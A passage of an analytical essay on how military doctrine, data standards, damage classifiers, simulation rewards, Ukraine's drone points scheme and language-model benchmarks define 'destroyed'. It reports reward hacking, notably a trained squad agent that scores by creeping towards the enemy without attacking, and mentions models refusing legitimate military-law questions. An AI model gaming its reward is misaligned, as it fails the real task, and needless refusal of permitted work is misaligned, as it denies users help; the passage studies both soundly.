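After an attack, American analysts enter their findings in a shared intelligence database. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the fields in their 2019 instruction on combat assessment, since replaced:

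| Field | Optional? |
|---|---|
| Level of physical damage | No |
| Confidence in that level | No |
| Percentage damaged and percentage destroyed | Yes |
| Level of functional damage | No |
| Operational status: operational, limited or non-operational | No |
| Minimum and maximum recuperation times | Yes |
| Unit of time: minutes, hours or days | Yes |

An analyst can therefore complete a radar's record, marking the radar "destroyed", "functionally destroyed" and "non-operational", without estimating how long it will stay that way. Someone who opens the record a month later cannot tell whether it is still likely to be accurate.

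The unit of time is a separate optional field, so under these rules an analyst could enter a minimum of "3" without specifying hours or days. Elsewhere in the instruction, the Joint Chiefs express recuperation in hours, days or months, but the database field allows minutes and not months. An analyst has to enter an estimate of six months as about 180 days, which makes it look more exact than it is.

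An analyst who has to enter a recuperation time without evidence will make one up, and software will treat the invented number like any other. That is a good reason to leave the field optional, but it would be better to require either an estimate or the word "unknown". Readers could then tell whether the analyst didn't know the time or forgot to enter it.

The list of fields also leaves out whether the force achieved its task, although that is one of the three parts of a functional damage assessment. The analyst may explain it in the accompanying narrative, but a program that reads only the fields gets the radar's condition but not the effect the attackers wanted. Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the desired effect either, which is one of the cases in which the Joint Chiefs allow a task assessment of "unknown".

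The instruction for the level of functional damage refers analysts to the definitions of *physical* damage. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the same appendix defines both. But a programmer who followed the instruction literally would build a menu with the wrong values.

Records can also be slow to change. The command that assesses an attack may lack the authority to edit the target's record, so it sends its findings to the organization responsible for it. This protects the database from careless edits, but it adds a step between learning that a radar works again and correcting the entry where it is listed as destroyed.

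### Shared data models

Allies also have to exchange information between national command systems that store it differently. A group of nations called the Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP) developed a common data model, the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM). It specifies what kinds of things a shared database can hold and how they relate. NATO gave it the standard number STANAG 5525, according to Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute.

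JC3IEDM has separate entries for actions, objects, capabilities, plans and orders, and the data that goes with a report. This suits targeting well, because the attack on a radar is an action, the radar is an object, and detecting aircraft is a capability. A report that the radar is wrecked can be recorded without replacing the order to wreck it.

An older command data model similarly stored the order's verb as a code and, in a separate entry, a named unit's estimate of how well the action had met its aim. It also timed actions in seconds, counting from the start of the twentieth century, but the timing of an attack does not define the verb.

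*Shared Operational Picture Exchange Services (SOPES) Information Exchange Data Model (IEDM)* (2009), from the software standards body Object Management Group, builds on JC3IEDM and lists ten categories of capability, including surveillance, mobility, fire, transmission and maintenance. A program can therefore record that a type of radar has a surveillance capability, which is most of the information it needs to identify the radar's function.

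Repair is harder to represent because the model's category for maintenance capability describes who or what can do maintenance, not when a particular radar will work again.

The specification also has rules that software can check. For example, a record of a fire capability must carry the category code "FIRE". In the 2009 text, the entry for transmission capability describes it as information about *storage* capabilities, apparently because someone copied the description from the previous entry. A program that enforces the rules would reject mismatched codes, but it would accept correctly coded records without detecting this mistake.

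The MIP Information Model succeeded JC3IEDM. USAREUR-AF's *MIP Information Model (MIM)* (2026), a draft reference from the U.S. Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, traces the model back to work that began in 1992. The headquarters' data team marked the draft as unofficial and for planning training only. The draft is evidence that the team was preparing to teach the model in March 2026, but not that troops were using it in operations.

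Map symbols have less room for detail than databases do. In the American standard MIL-STD-2525C, each symbol has a code in which a single letter gives the object's status. Carmenta's *MIL-STD-2525C Appendix E SIDC identifiers*, documentation for a mapping program, gives the meanings of these letters for one family of symbols:

- C is "Present/Fully capable".
- D is "Present/Damaged".
- X is "Present/Destroyed".
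- F is "Present/Full to capacity".

Two further letters mark things that are planned and units that are present. Because an operator can enter only one letter, they have to choose between descriptions that can be true at the same time. A power station with a burnt-out canteen is damaged but fully capable, and a hospital can be damaged and full. An intact radar whose crew has fled fits none of the four descriptions well, and none of them lets the operator record that the condition is unknown.

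A single letter suits a symbol that a commander has to read at a glance. It becomes a problem if another program takes the letter from the map and treats it as the whole assessment.

### Orders as sentences

A data model can store an order, but people also want software to read orders directly. In the early 2000s, researchers began developing Battle Management Language (BML), a formal language for orders and reports that command systems, simulated forces and eventually robots could all process. NATO RTO's *2010 Coalition Battle Management Language Workshop* (2010) describes it as unambiguous.

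Two researchers, Schade and Hieb, wrote the preferred grammar. A set of NATO lecture slides, *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) and C2SIM*, gives this example of an order:

`pursue BtlC CavB En towards Z at now in order to destroy En`

The grammar gives each part of the order a fixed place:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Verb | pursue |
| Who gives the order | BtlC |
| Who carries it out | CavB |
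| Whom it affects | En, the enemy |
| Where | towards Z |
| Start time | now |
| End time | none, because this part is optional |
| Purpose | to destroy En |

A program can work out from this exactly who has to pursue whom and in which direction, but the grammar does not define what counts as destroying the enemy. If En is a battalion that has lost 30 per cent of its soldiers and is still fighting, CavB has met the artillery standard for destruction but not the tactical one.

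An end time would also not specify how long the enemy had to remain ineffective, because it would apply to the pursuit. CavB could stop at noon whether or not the enemy was destroyed.

The grammar improves on the Army's sample matrix by having a place for the purpose, but in this example the purpose is only another effect word. If the purpose were "in order to let the convoy cross the bridge", the unit could judge much better when it had done enough.

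The original plan was to follow the data format and the grammar with an ontology, a formal account of what the terms mean and how they relate. The slides report that developers merged the grammar into the other two parts, and that the first phase of the coalition version, C-BML, was an XML schema structured with Schade and Hieb's grammar. An XML schema specifies which labelled fields a message must contain and what can go in them. It can reject an order with no verb, but it cannot check whether sender and receiver mean the same thing by "destroy".

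### C2SIM and its trials

C-BML had a companion standard, the Military Scenario Definition Language, which describes the situation at the start of a simulation. C-BML carries orders and reports while the simulation runs. Fraunhofer (2019) reports that the two were difficult to use together, so the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) began work on a single replacement, C2SIM (command and control systems to simulation systems interoperation).

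Software generates C2SIM's message format from an ontology. Pullen and Corona describe three layers of it: a core with what almost any simulation would need, a military extension with what all kinds of forces share, and a land operations extension that takes over the functions of the two older standards. Developers can add other extensions, such as ones for air or naval operations.

An ontology is a better foundation than a message format alone, because its designers have to decide how their terms relate. It could include the rule that destroyed equipment is not operational, and software could then flag a report that lists the same radar as both destroyed and operational. But ontologies are mainly suited to describing kinds of things and their relationships, and are awkward for expressing a condition that must hold at every moment between 0200 and 0800.

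SISO published the main C2SIM standard and its land extension in 2020. *c2sim in nutshell*, from the Dutch research organization TNO, explains that C2SIM specifies what systems exchange, but not how they transport the messages or how developers build the systems. That makes the standard easier to adopt, but it also lets two simulators accept the same order to destroy a bridge and apply different rules about when the bridge counts as destroyed.

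Developers have tested C2SIM repeatedly. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* provides server logs from a test on 20 June 2019 at CWIX, NATO's annual exercise for checking whether systems can work together. It also has the orders from a smaller exercise and later versions of the software for CWIX in 2023 and 2024. Other programs there connect C2SIM to two simulators, VR-Forces and VBS3, and to a command system, SitaWare Headquarters.

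Logs and orders like these can show that messages arrive and that the receiving systems can read them. To test whether the systems interpret "destroy" the same way, someone would have to send the same order to several simulators, apply the same damage to the target in each, and compare when the simulated units stop attacking. If one unit stops when a bridge loses a span and another continues until the piers are gone, both simulators have processed the message correctly but are using different definitions of "destroy".

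It is less clear how widely forces use C2SIM outside trials. Systematic, which makes SitaWare Headquarters, reports that the software's rollout across NATO reached initial operating capability in March 2025. A NATO staff could link SitaWare to C2SIM through the existing connection, but the connection is not evidence that any staff routinely does so. NATO's modelling experts were still helping SISO develop open simulation standards in early 2025, according to Halldale's *NATO Pushes Forward on Simulation Standards* (2025).

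### The effects as formulas

Temporal logic is a branch of logic for statements about *when* things are true. Engineers use it to specify how machines must behave, for example that a lift's doors must stay shut whenever the lift is moving. It suits effects on targets because a commander usually cares about a whole stretch of time. Doctrine has no official formulas of this kind, but two symbols are enough to write plausible ones:

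- □[a, b] means "at every moment from a to b".
- ◇[a, b] means "at some moment from a to b".

As before, f(t) is the fraction of the target's function left at time t, the attack happens at time s, and the mission ends at time T. On the mission reading of "destroy", the three main effects are:

- Destroy: □[s, T] (f(t) = 0)
- Neutralize: □[a, b] (f(t) = 0)
- Suppress: □[a, b] (f(t) < θ)

θ (theta) is the level of function the target needs for its own task. A mission to "neutralize" or "suppress" includes a stated period, from a to b. Under the strict reading of "destroy", the period has no end, so T is infinite.

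Take the air defence radar with a normal range of 200 kilometres, whose missile battery needs 100 kilometres of warning. Measured by range, θ is 0.5. A force attacks the radar at 0200 during a mission that ends at 0800, and this follows:

| Time | Range | f(t) |
|---|---|---|
| From 0200 until 0500 | None | 0 |
| From 0500 until 0700 | 80 km | 0.4 |
| From 0700 to 0800 | 140 km | 0.7 |

Whether the attack succeeded depends on the order:

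| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy | Failed at 0500, when some function returned |
| Neutralize from 0200 to 0400 | Achieved |
| Suppress from 0200 to 0600 | Achieved, because 80 km is too little for the battery |
| Suppress from 0200 to 0800 | Failed at 0700 |

A program that has f(t) can produce this table without judging what the words mean. The formulas also make missing values obvious. Nobody can check the formula for "neutralize", □[a, b] (f(t) = 0), until someone has filled in a and b, even though the entry in the Army's matrix looks complete.

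The conditions also differ in how much error they tolerate. For the suppression order that ends at 0600, the radar's range could have been almost 20 kilometres greater without changing the result. A condition of exactly zero has no such margin, so even a brief output or a small measuring error would make it false.

The formulas rank the effects by strength. A timeline that satisfies "destroy" also satisfies "neutralize" for any period within the mission, and one that satisfies "neutralize" also satisfies "suppress" for the same period. This ranking is convenient for a program but could mislead a planner, because a commander who orders a weaker effect may not want the stronger one. For example, a force that hopes to capture and use an airfield may not want it destroyed.

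Adding a limit on the harm can rule that out. For a power station that should stop during a mission and be running again within a week, the order could be:

□[s, T] (f(t) = 0) AND ◇[T, T + 7 days] (f(t) ≥ 0.9)

But the second half of the formula depends on what the enemy's engineers do. If they could restore the station in three days but decide not to, the condition fails even though the attackers caused no more damage than the order allowed. The commander wanted a station that engineers *could* restore in a week, and the formula cannot express that.

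### Did not work, or could not

The formula for "destroy" has the same weakness. Most definitions require that a destroyed target be unable to function, but the formula requires only that it did not function. Suppose a bomb misses the radar by a kilometre, but the crew keeps the radar switched off from 0200 to 0800. If f(t) measures what the radar does, it is zero throughout the mission, and all three formulas are true of an undamaged radar.

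This result is acceptable for "suppress", because the battery had too little warning, as the attackers intended. It is also defensible for "neutralize", since the radar was ineffective for the stated period, but it is wrong for "destroy".

One way to sort this out is to split f(t) in two. Let o(t) be the target's output, meaning what it actually does at time t, and c(t) its capacity, meaning the most it could do then if its crew tried. Output can never exceed capacity:

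o(t) ≤ c(t)

"Destroy" then requires c(t) to be zero throughout the mission, but analysts can at best observe o(t). The inequality lets them rule out destruction but not confirm it. If the radar detects an aircraft at 0500, its capacity is above zero, so it is not destroyed. If it detects nothing all night, its capacity could be anything from zero to normal.

Even output can be hard to observe, because the symbol □ covers every moment, while a satellite may pass over only twice during the mission. The radar could work for two hours between the passes and appear silent during both.

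A formula for "cannot" needs a model of what the enemy could do about the loss. Let Π be the set of plans open to the enemy, such as switching the radar on, repairing the processor or fetching a spare. Let o_π(t) be the radar's output if the enemy follows plan π. The radar is destroyed for the mission if:

for every plan π in Π: □[s, T] (o_π(t) = 0)

This gives the right answer for the radar that its crew has switched off, because one of the plans is to switch it on again. It also makes repair capacity explicit. Suppose the processor has burnt out and would take 12 days to repair, but a depot has a spare that could be delivered and working by 0700. One plan restores some output before 0800, so the radar is not destroyed. If the depot is missing from the program's data, the program will wrongly classify the radar as destroyed, and its output will not show the mistake.

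The formula needs another condition to handle jamming. While a force jams the radar, the crew may have no plan that lets them detect anything, so the formula counts an undamaged radar as destroyed. To exclude this case, the program has to work out what would happen if the attacker did nothing more. The jammed radar would recover at once, so it would not count as destroyed.

Somebody also has to decide what goes into Π. If Π includes bringing in another radar by lorry, and the lorry would arrive at 0500, then a radar in pieces does not count as destroyed under this test. That makes sense if the target is the function, because the enemy can soon detect aircraft again, but not if the target is the radar set.

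Building such a model for a whole force would take a lot of work, but people have begun on the structure. *The Missions & Means Framework (MMF) Ontology*, by Deitz, Michaelis and colleagues, turns the framework that links damaged parts to capabilities and tasks into an ontology for matching military assets to mission objectives. Such an ontology could supply two of the five missing items, the function and the objective, but not which spare parts an enemy has in store.

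### Allowing "unknown"

Another remedy is to let a statement be true, false or unknown. A program can still draw some conclusions when some facts are unknown. In the building with three generators, "the building has power" is true if one generator works, even if the state of the other two is unknown. If the main generator is wrecked and the state of both backups is unknown, whether the building has power is also unknown.

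The Joint Chiefs assume that the backups work. This gives a commander a more useful and usually more accurate answer, but a program should record the assumption along with the result.

An "unknown" status could also stop a database from presenting outdated reports as current. If an attack on 1 June puts a radar out of action for at least four days, software could change its status from "non-operational" to "unknown" on 5 June unless a newer report arrives. For this to work, the American record would have to require the minimum recuperation time and its unit whenever an estimate exists, and "unknown" would have to be added to the 2019 list of operational status values.

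Analysts may mark a task "unknown" because they lack information about the target or because they don't know what the planners wanted. More satellite images might solve the first problem, and a call to the planners would solve the second. Separate values for the two cases would let a program send each question to the right people.

A program that recommends whether to attack again also needs a rule for what to do when the damage assessment is "unknown". The commander should set that rule for each kind of target, because the consequences of wrongly attacking again and of wrongly holding off vary so much between targets.

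## What damage classifiers, simulations and scoring systems count as destroyed

A program can check whether a radar's function stayed at zero only if someone measures that function, which is slow and often impossible. Developers of software for assessing damage or planning battles therefore use a *proxy*, something easier to measure, such as how a roof looks from above or how much "health" a simulated unit has left. Ukraine also uses a proxy when it rewards drone units for strikes they can prove on video. A proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with the function it replaces.

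### Image classifiers

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into categories from examples that people have labelled. For damaged buildings, the standard examples come from *xBD*, a dataset that Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) built from satellite images taken before and after 19 natural disasters. Some of the team worked for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, but they built the dataset for disaster relief, and it contains no war damage. It has 850,736 building outlines. The counts for the separate damage levels add up to exactly half that number, presumably because each building appears once before the disaster and once after it.

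Annotators gave each building one of four levels:

| Level | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| No damage | No water, burn marks or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, cracks, missing pieces of roof, water around the building, or a volcanic flow nearby |
| Major damage | A partly collapsed wall or roof, water or mud around the building, or a volcanic flow reaching it |
| Destroyed | A building that is scorched, has collapsed, is partly or wholly under water or mud, or has gone |

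The definitions are based only on what is visible, so a power station with a scorched roof counts as "destroyed" even if every generator is running, and a headquarters with wrecked radios under an intact roof counts as "no damage". The levels also overlap, since a building surrounded by water fits both "minor" and "major". Gupta and colleagues describe the scale as a first attempt at a common standard, not an authoritative rating. It suits relief workers, who mainly need to know where to send help.

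Not all users of the scale define "destroyed" the same way. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) uses the scale to label satellite images of buildings already labeled from drone images, and measures how often the two sets of labels disagree. It summarizes "destroyed" as having no standing structure, so a scorched building whose walls still stand is destroyed under the scale's original wording but not under the summary.

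Accuracy figures for these classifiers can mislead because most buildings in xBD are undamaged. A program that labelled every building "no damage" would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer macro-F1, a score that gives each damage level equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Recent models score about 0.80 (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*).

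Guo and colleagues then tested whether nine such models based their labels on the building or on its surroundings. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. The researchers also moved images of intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods, leaving the buildings' pixels unchanged. In disasters other than floods, the models labelled 73 to 87 per cent of these buildings as damaged.

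Such mistakes barely affect the overall score, because damage in xBD is usually clustered. Excluding floods, only 10 per cent of its damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43 per cent.

The tests used natural disasters, so the error rates may differ in war. But missile and artillery strikes can also leave one damaged building in an intact street, and the same weakness would make a classifier likely to miss an accurate strike on a single headquarters. In a heavily bombed district, it might label a working headquarters damaged because its neighbours are in ruins. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that reduces this second kind of error by 40 to 69 per cent. On artificial images of a single damaged building, it raises the detection rate from 1–6 per cent to 13–39 per cent, so it still misses most of them.

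One classifier does use images of war damage. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) labels a patch of farmland "bombed" if it has at least one crater of any size. A farmer could probably still plough most of a field with one small crater, while unexploded shells, which the system cannot detect, may make a field unusable even if it has no craters.

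None of these systems estimates a building's function or its recuperation time. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways researchers define the task. In each of them, the program outputs a damage label, whether for a piece of an image, each pixel or each building. The paper also reports that models still have difficulty with disasters and regions they were not trained on, and that experts still make most rapid damage maps by eye.

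Some datasets include a level called "possibly damaged". Cioppa and colleagues point out that this label describes the annotator's doubt, not the building's condition. They mention a proposal to relabel these buildings as intact, which would be convenient for training but would record uncertain cases as undamaged.

### Simulated battles

A simulator records each unit's condition rather than inferring it from a picture. But its designers decide what the record contains, and it is often a single number.

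*TABX* (2026) describes a battle simulator in which each unit has a health value. At every step, the program in training receives a reward equal to the change in this quantity:

average health of its own side − average health of the enemy

Health here is a fraction of each unit's maximum. Against a missile battery of one radar, one command vehicle and eight launchers, all at full health, wrecking the radar earns 0.1 and wrecking three launchers earns 0.3. Like the artillery percentages, the reward does not depend on which elements are lost. Jamming the radar earns nothing because it leaves the radar's health unchanged. The simulator also adds 1 point for winning the battle, so jamming can still raise the score if it leads to a victory.

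*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) describes wargaming research using a simulation in which units start with 100 strength points. A unit that falls below 50 counts as "ineffective" and leaves the game for good. A fixed threshold ignores the differences between real units, but it is easy to compute.

Their scoring also rewards holding the objective, which is the only city on the map. Removing an enemy unit is worth 100 points in total, while holding the city earns 24 points per phase of a 40-phase game, so holding it for five phases is worth more than removing one unit.

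### When the reward replaces the order

Scores matter more when a program learns from them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The reward is its only information about what the commander wants, so it takes the place of the order.

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a scenario in which a force has to cross a dry riverbed, "neutralize" the enemy and control certain places. The reward is 10 points for crossing and 10 for each enemy unit *destroyed*. Keeping the enemy pinned down during the crossing would neutralize it but earn no points.

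A second simulator in the same work gives a reward of 0.5 for damaging an enemy unit and 1.0 for destroying one, with equal penalties for friendly losses and a small penalty for distance from the goal. The trained program cut average friendly casualties from about 4 to 0.4 and raised enemy casualties from 5.4 to 8.4, compared with a commander program that followed expert rules. But the work warns that such programs sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator to earn more reward.

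A recent example comes from the U.S. Army Cyber Institute. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype that is meant to suggest plans to leaders of small units. In its test, a squad of about ten soldiers has the task "attack to destroy" against a squad of similar size. Corbett takes this to mean making the enemy ineffective, which people typically measure by the fall in enemy numbers. These are the rewards:

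| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Whole enemy unit killed (ends the episode) | +5 |
| Whole friendly squad killed (ends the episode) | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Reaching the limit of 5,000 steps (ends the episode) | 0 |

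The bonus for approaching looks tiny, but the squad can earn it thousands of times. Suppose that the enemy squad is guarding a road, that our squad starts 1,500 metres away, and that it makes one decision per step. Here are two plans:

| | Attack | Creep |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1,000 decisions: +2.00 | 5,000 decisions of 20 cm each: +10.00 |
| Ten enemies killed | +4.50 | 0 |
| Enemy unit killed | +5.00 | 0 |
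| Four friendly soldiers killed | −2.00 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9.50** | **10.00** |

The creeping squad scores more, although it stops 500 metres short and all ten enemies are still guarding the road. A squad can also score by pacing back and forth, since a step forward and a step back together add 0.0012 points, or 3 points over 5,000 decisions. Rewarding each metre gained and deducting the same amount for each metre lost would fix both problems.

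The published results look rather like this. The highest-scoring version averaged 8.66 and killed nobody. Another averaged 8.20 with no kills and no losses, and since it had no separate reward for exploring, the approach bonus is the only listed source of its points. The one version that killed an enemy per episode averaged 2.04. (That version had its rewards for squad kills and losses switched off, so its score isn't directly comparable.)

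Corbett blames the failure on training that settled too early on a mediocre route, and suggests starting from the human leader's own plan. That may be right, but the reward table offers a further reason. Training discounts a reward by 1 per cent for each step of delay, so a 5-point prize 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.0002 at the start, a tenth of the bonus for one step forward. After discounting, the attack still narrowly beats creeping, but a program that has never made a kill by chance has almost nothing to guide it towards one. The text also mentions a small penalty at every step, which would make creeping less attractive, but the table does not include it.

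### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme scores real attacks. Units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the country's battlefield software, and specialists check it. Verified results earn points, which units spend on drones and other equipment in an online government market. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that by August 2026 units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year.

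Nobody outside the scheme can give a full list of current values, because they are now classified, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* and Kabachynskyi, a writer for a Ukrainian government-run outlet, gave the same figures for tanks when the values were still public. The latest public information is:

| Result | Points |
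|---|---|
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Infantryman killed or gravely wounded | 12, after earlier increases |
| Drone operator killed | Twice the value of an infantryman, since April 2026 |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times the value of a propeller-driven one, from December 2026 |

The number of points for a tank is uncertain even for 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put it at eight in August, but Vision IAS's *Ukraine gamifies the war* (2025) still gave 40 in November.

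If the figures of 40 points for a destroyed tank and 20 for a damaged one are right, two damaged tanks score as much as one destroyed tank. That makes some sense, because a workshop may return a damaged tank to battle. But a tank that loses a track halfway through an attack may be out of that attack just as a burnt-out tank is, and it scores half as much. The scoring also gives a unit a reason to hit a disabled tank again. A second hit may be wise if the enemy could tow the tank away that night, but wasteful if nobody could reach it.

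The scheme requires at least two videos for each claim. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), drone pilot Denys N. says that one must come from the attacking drone as it approaches and another from a second drone that shows the result. Often one is missing because the attacking drone's camera cuts out or the second drone is busy elsewhere. Another operator said his regiment flies missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind enemy lines that earn nothing because nobody can film the outcome.

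A verified hit is not necessarily a destroyed target. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) explains that a "hit" means only that the drone struck what it was aiming at. The 819,737 video-confirmed hits that Military Times (2026) reports for 2025 are likewise not necessarily destroyed targets.

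### How the points change behaviour

Units seem to respond to the point values. Shevko reports that when infantry were worth few points, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles while enemy soldiers came dangerously close. Ukraine then raised the value of infantry from two points to six. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister in charge, said this doubled the number of enemies destroyed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press, citing *Politico*. The claim is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the points from other changes at the front. Some of the rise may also have come from teams filming kills they previously hadn't bothered to report.

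Critics think the values still distort units' choices. In 2025 Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained that the scheme rewarded killing "cannon fodder" and gave units no incentive to hunt air defence systems. He also objected that a skilled drone operator scored lower than an infantryman, a ranking Ukraine has since reversed. Shevko describes units that kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors, leaving positions exposed.

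Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal. Units may prefer targets that earn many points but matter little, or send several drones at a target that another team is already attacking. The deeper objection is that the people who set the points have to decide whether any destroyed equipment counts as success, or only strikes that break up an attack or change the front line.

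Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, defends the scheme and blames the abuses on a minority of selfish commanders. He describes two units that jointly hit three vehicles and each insisted that the other take the credit. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that the scheme gives units a lawful and faster way to get equipment, and that it shows obeying the law of war can be compatible with efficiency. Laichter explains that the scheme is also meant to let the government set the priorities while commanders choose equipment that suits their crews.

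The critics are right about the risk, but as the defenders point out, officials can change a bad value once they notice its effects, and they have done so repeatedly. This answers only part of the criticism, because changing values cannot help with results that nobody can film.

The same difficulty appears in judging the whole Russian army. Ukraine reported that its drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026. One analyst told The Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves at this rate of losses, while another said that its forces were not shrinking significantly. It is unclear how many of the wounded return to fight. The count is evidence that the army's ability to function is under pressure, but it doesn't measure how much of that ability is left.

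### Different proxies, different errors

| | What it measures | What it leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The appearance of a building and its surroundings | The contents, the function and the repair time | Missing a precise strike, or labelling an intact building damaged |
| Simulation reward | Health, kills, movement or ground held | Anything the designers did not model or reward | Choosing a high-scoring plan that fails the mission |
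| Ukrainian points | Results that people can verify on video | Unfilmed results, later repairs and much of the tactical context | Choosing targets that pay well and film well |

A program in a simulator and a drone crew at the front both adapt to the score, so a small flaw in it can grow into a large one. Buildings don't adapt to a classifier's labels, so its errors come mainly from poor evidence and misleading patterns learnt in training. Small flaws in a classifier could grow in the same way if someone used its labels to reward pilots, or if an enemy learnt to fake the damage it detects. Since "scorched" counts as destroyed in xBD, a fire on the roof of a working building might be enough to get it labelled destroyed.

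### The case for simple proxies

The best argument for proxies is that without them there is often no answer. Rapid mapping services produce damage maps within hours of a disaster, while it can take weeks to find out which functions a damaged building can still perform. A rough map is good enough for deciding which buildings to inspect first, as long as the inspections take place.

Proxies are also easy to check. Two people watching the same video can agree that a turret has come off, but they may argue at length about whether an air defence network is "neutralized". Anyone who reads the reward table in Corbett can discover the creeping squad problem with simple arithmetic. A vaguer instruction to "achieve the commander's intent" would have hidden the mistake.

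Proxies are often right. A collapsed factory rarely produces anything, and a tank without a turret does not fire. Most disagreements concern the middle of the scale, which includes damaged buildings, disabled vehicles and wounded soldiers, so extra evidence is most useful there. An army could take a random sample of targets recorded as destroyed and another of targets recorded as merely damaged, then check a week later whether each target was working. The results would show how far to trust each label, and officials could use them to adjust the points.

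## How well language models handle doctrinal meaning

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Unlike an image classifier, it can process the order, the damage report and the manual together, so in principle it could determine whether a target is "destroyed" in the sense the commander meant. Models score well on tests that list the correct rule among wrong ones. They do much worse when they have to draw a conclusion from facts in several documents without being prompted to.

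### Why a model may misread "destroy"

Most writing about destroyed things has nothing to do with doctrine. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, collected 8,119 public American defence documents, which came to about 126 million tokens (words and pieces of words). Large models learn from trillions of tokens, and in a training set of ten trillion, those documents would make up about 0.001 per cent. A model that follows the most common use of "destroyed" will interpret it as describing wreckage.

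Confusing a word's military and everyday senses is probably the least serious problem for a strong model, because the surrounding text usually shows which sense applies. For example, a page about commanders and re-attack recommendations is plainly military. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models still refused legitimate questions about military rules, apparently because the everyday associations of words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. "Destroy" could do the same, although no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions.

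Conflicts between manuals are harder to handle. A model can learn both the Army's and the cyberspace definition of "disrupt" perfectly and still apply the wrong one. Further training on the manuals will not help unless the order or plan shows which manual was used to write it.

The relevant facts may also be spread across different documents. A damage report may describe a radar as destroyed, while the objective is in the order, the end of the mission is in a timetable and the repair estimate is in an intelligence annex. A model needs all four documents and has to connect the facts in them.

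### High scores on stated rules

Johns and colleagues tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models scored above 93 per cent in most of the twelve categories, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent. Those models are now old, and current ones would very likely do at least as well.

One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the force takes feasible precautions. The other options are that any civilian death rules out an attack, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can choose correctly without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive here, which a commander would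 have to decide.

Johns and colleagues also based each question on a single source document to avoid ambiguous answers, but this removes one of the main difficulties with "destroy". They found that models did worse at weighing competing values or resolving ambiguity, and they warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready to act alone.

Park and colleagues came closer to testing military vocabulary. They trained a small model, Salute-LLM, on doctrine and defence news, then compared it with general models. Four of their eight types of question are about doctrine:

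| Doctrine task | Multiple-choice questions | Qwen3-8B, a general model | Salute-LLM, of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept or distinction | 114 | 73.7% | 86.0% |
| Explain the purpose of a role, unit or doctrine | 149 | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| Explain a process or structure | 215 | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Explain conditions, limits and exceptions | 170 | 71.2% | 80.6% |

GPT-5, which did not have this special training, scored 92.2 per cent across the whole test, including questions about news. Scores were lower when models had to write their own answers, with GPT-5 averaging 72.3 out of 100 and Salute-LLM 64.5.

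The distinctions can be fine. In one example from the training data, the question is why "dynamic target" is an incorrect term, and the answer is that "dynamic" describes a targeting process, not a type of target. But the question refers only to "the doctrine", without naming a manual. A question about the meaning of "disrupt" that also named no manual would have at least two correct answers.

Park and colleagues required every question to be answerable from one passage and ruled out hypothetical scenarios in doctrine questions. They could therefore ask how "neutralize" is defined, but could not describe a damaged radar and ask whether the attack had neutralized it.

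### Low scores on inference

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) set twenty models the harder task of writing a mission analysis from the documents that a planning staff might receive in a fictional crisis. A mission analysis is the brief in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Each of the ten crises had ten to twelve documents, which were deliberately incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the briefs against them.

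The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate depended heavily on where the answer came from:

| Source of the answer | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58.1% |
| Combined from several facts | 49.0% |
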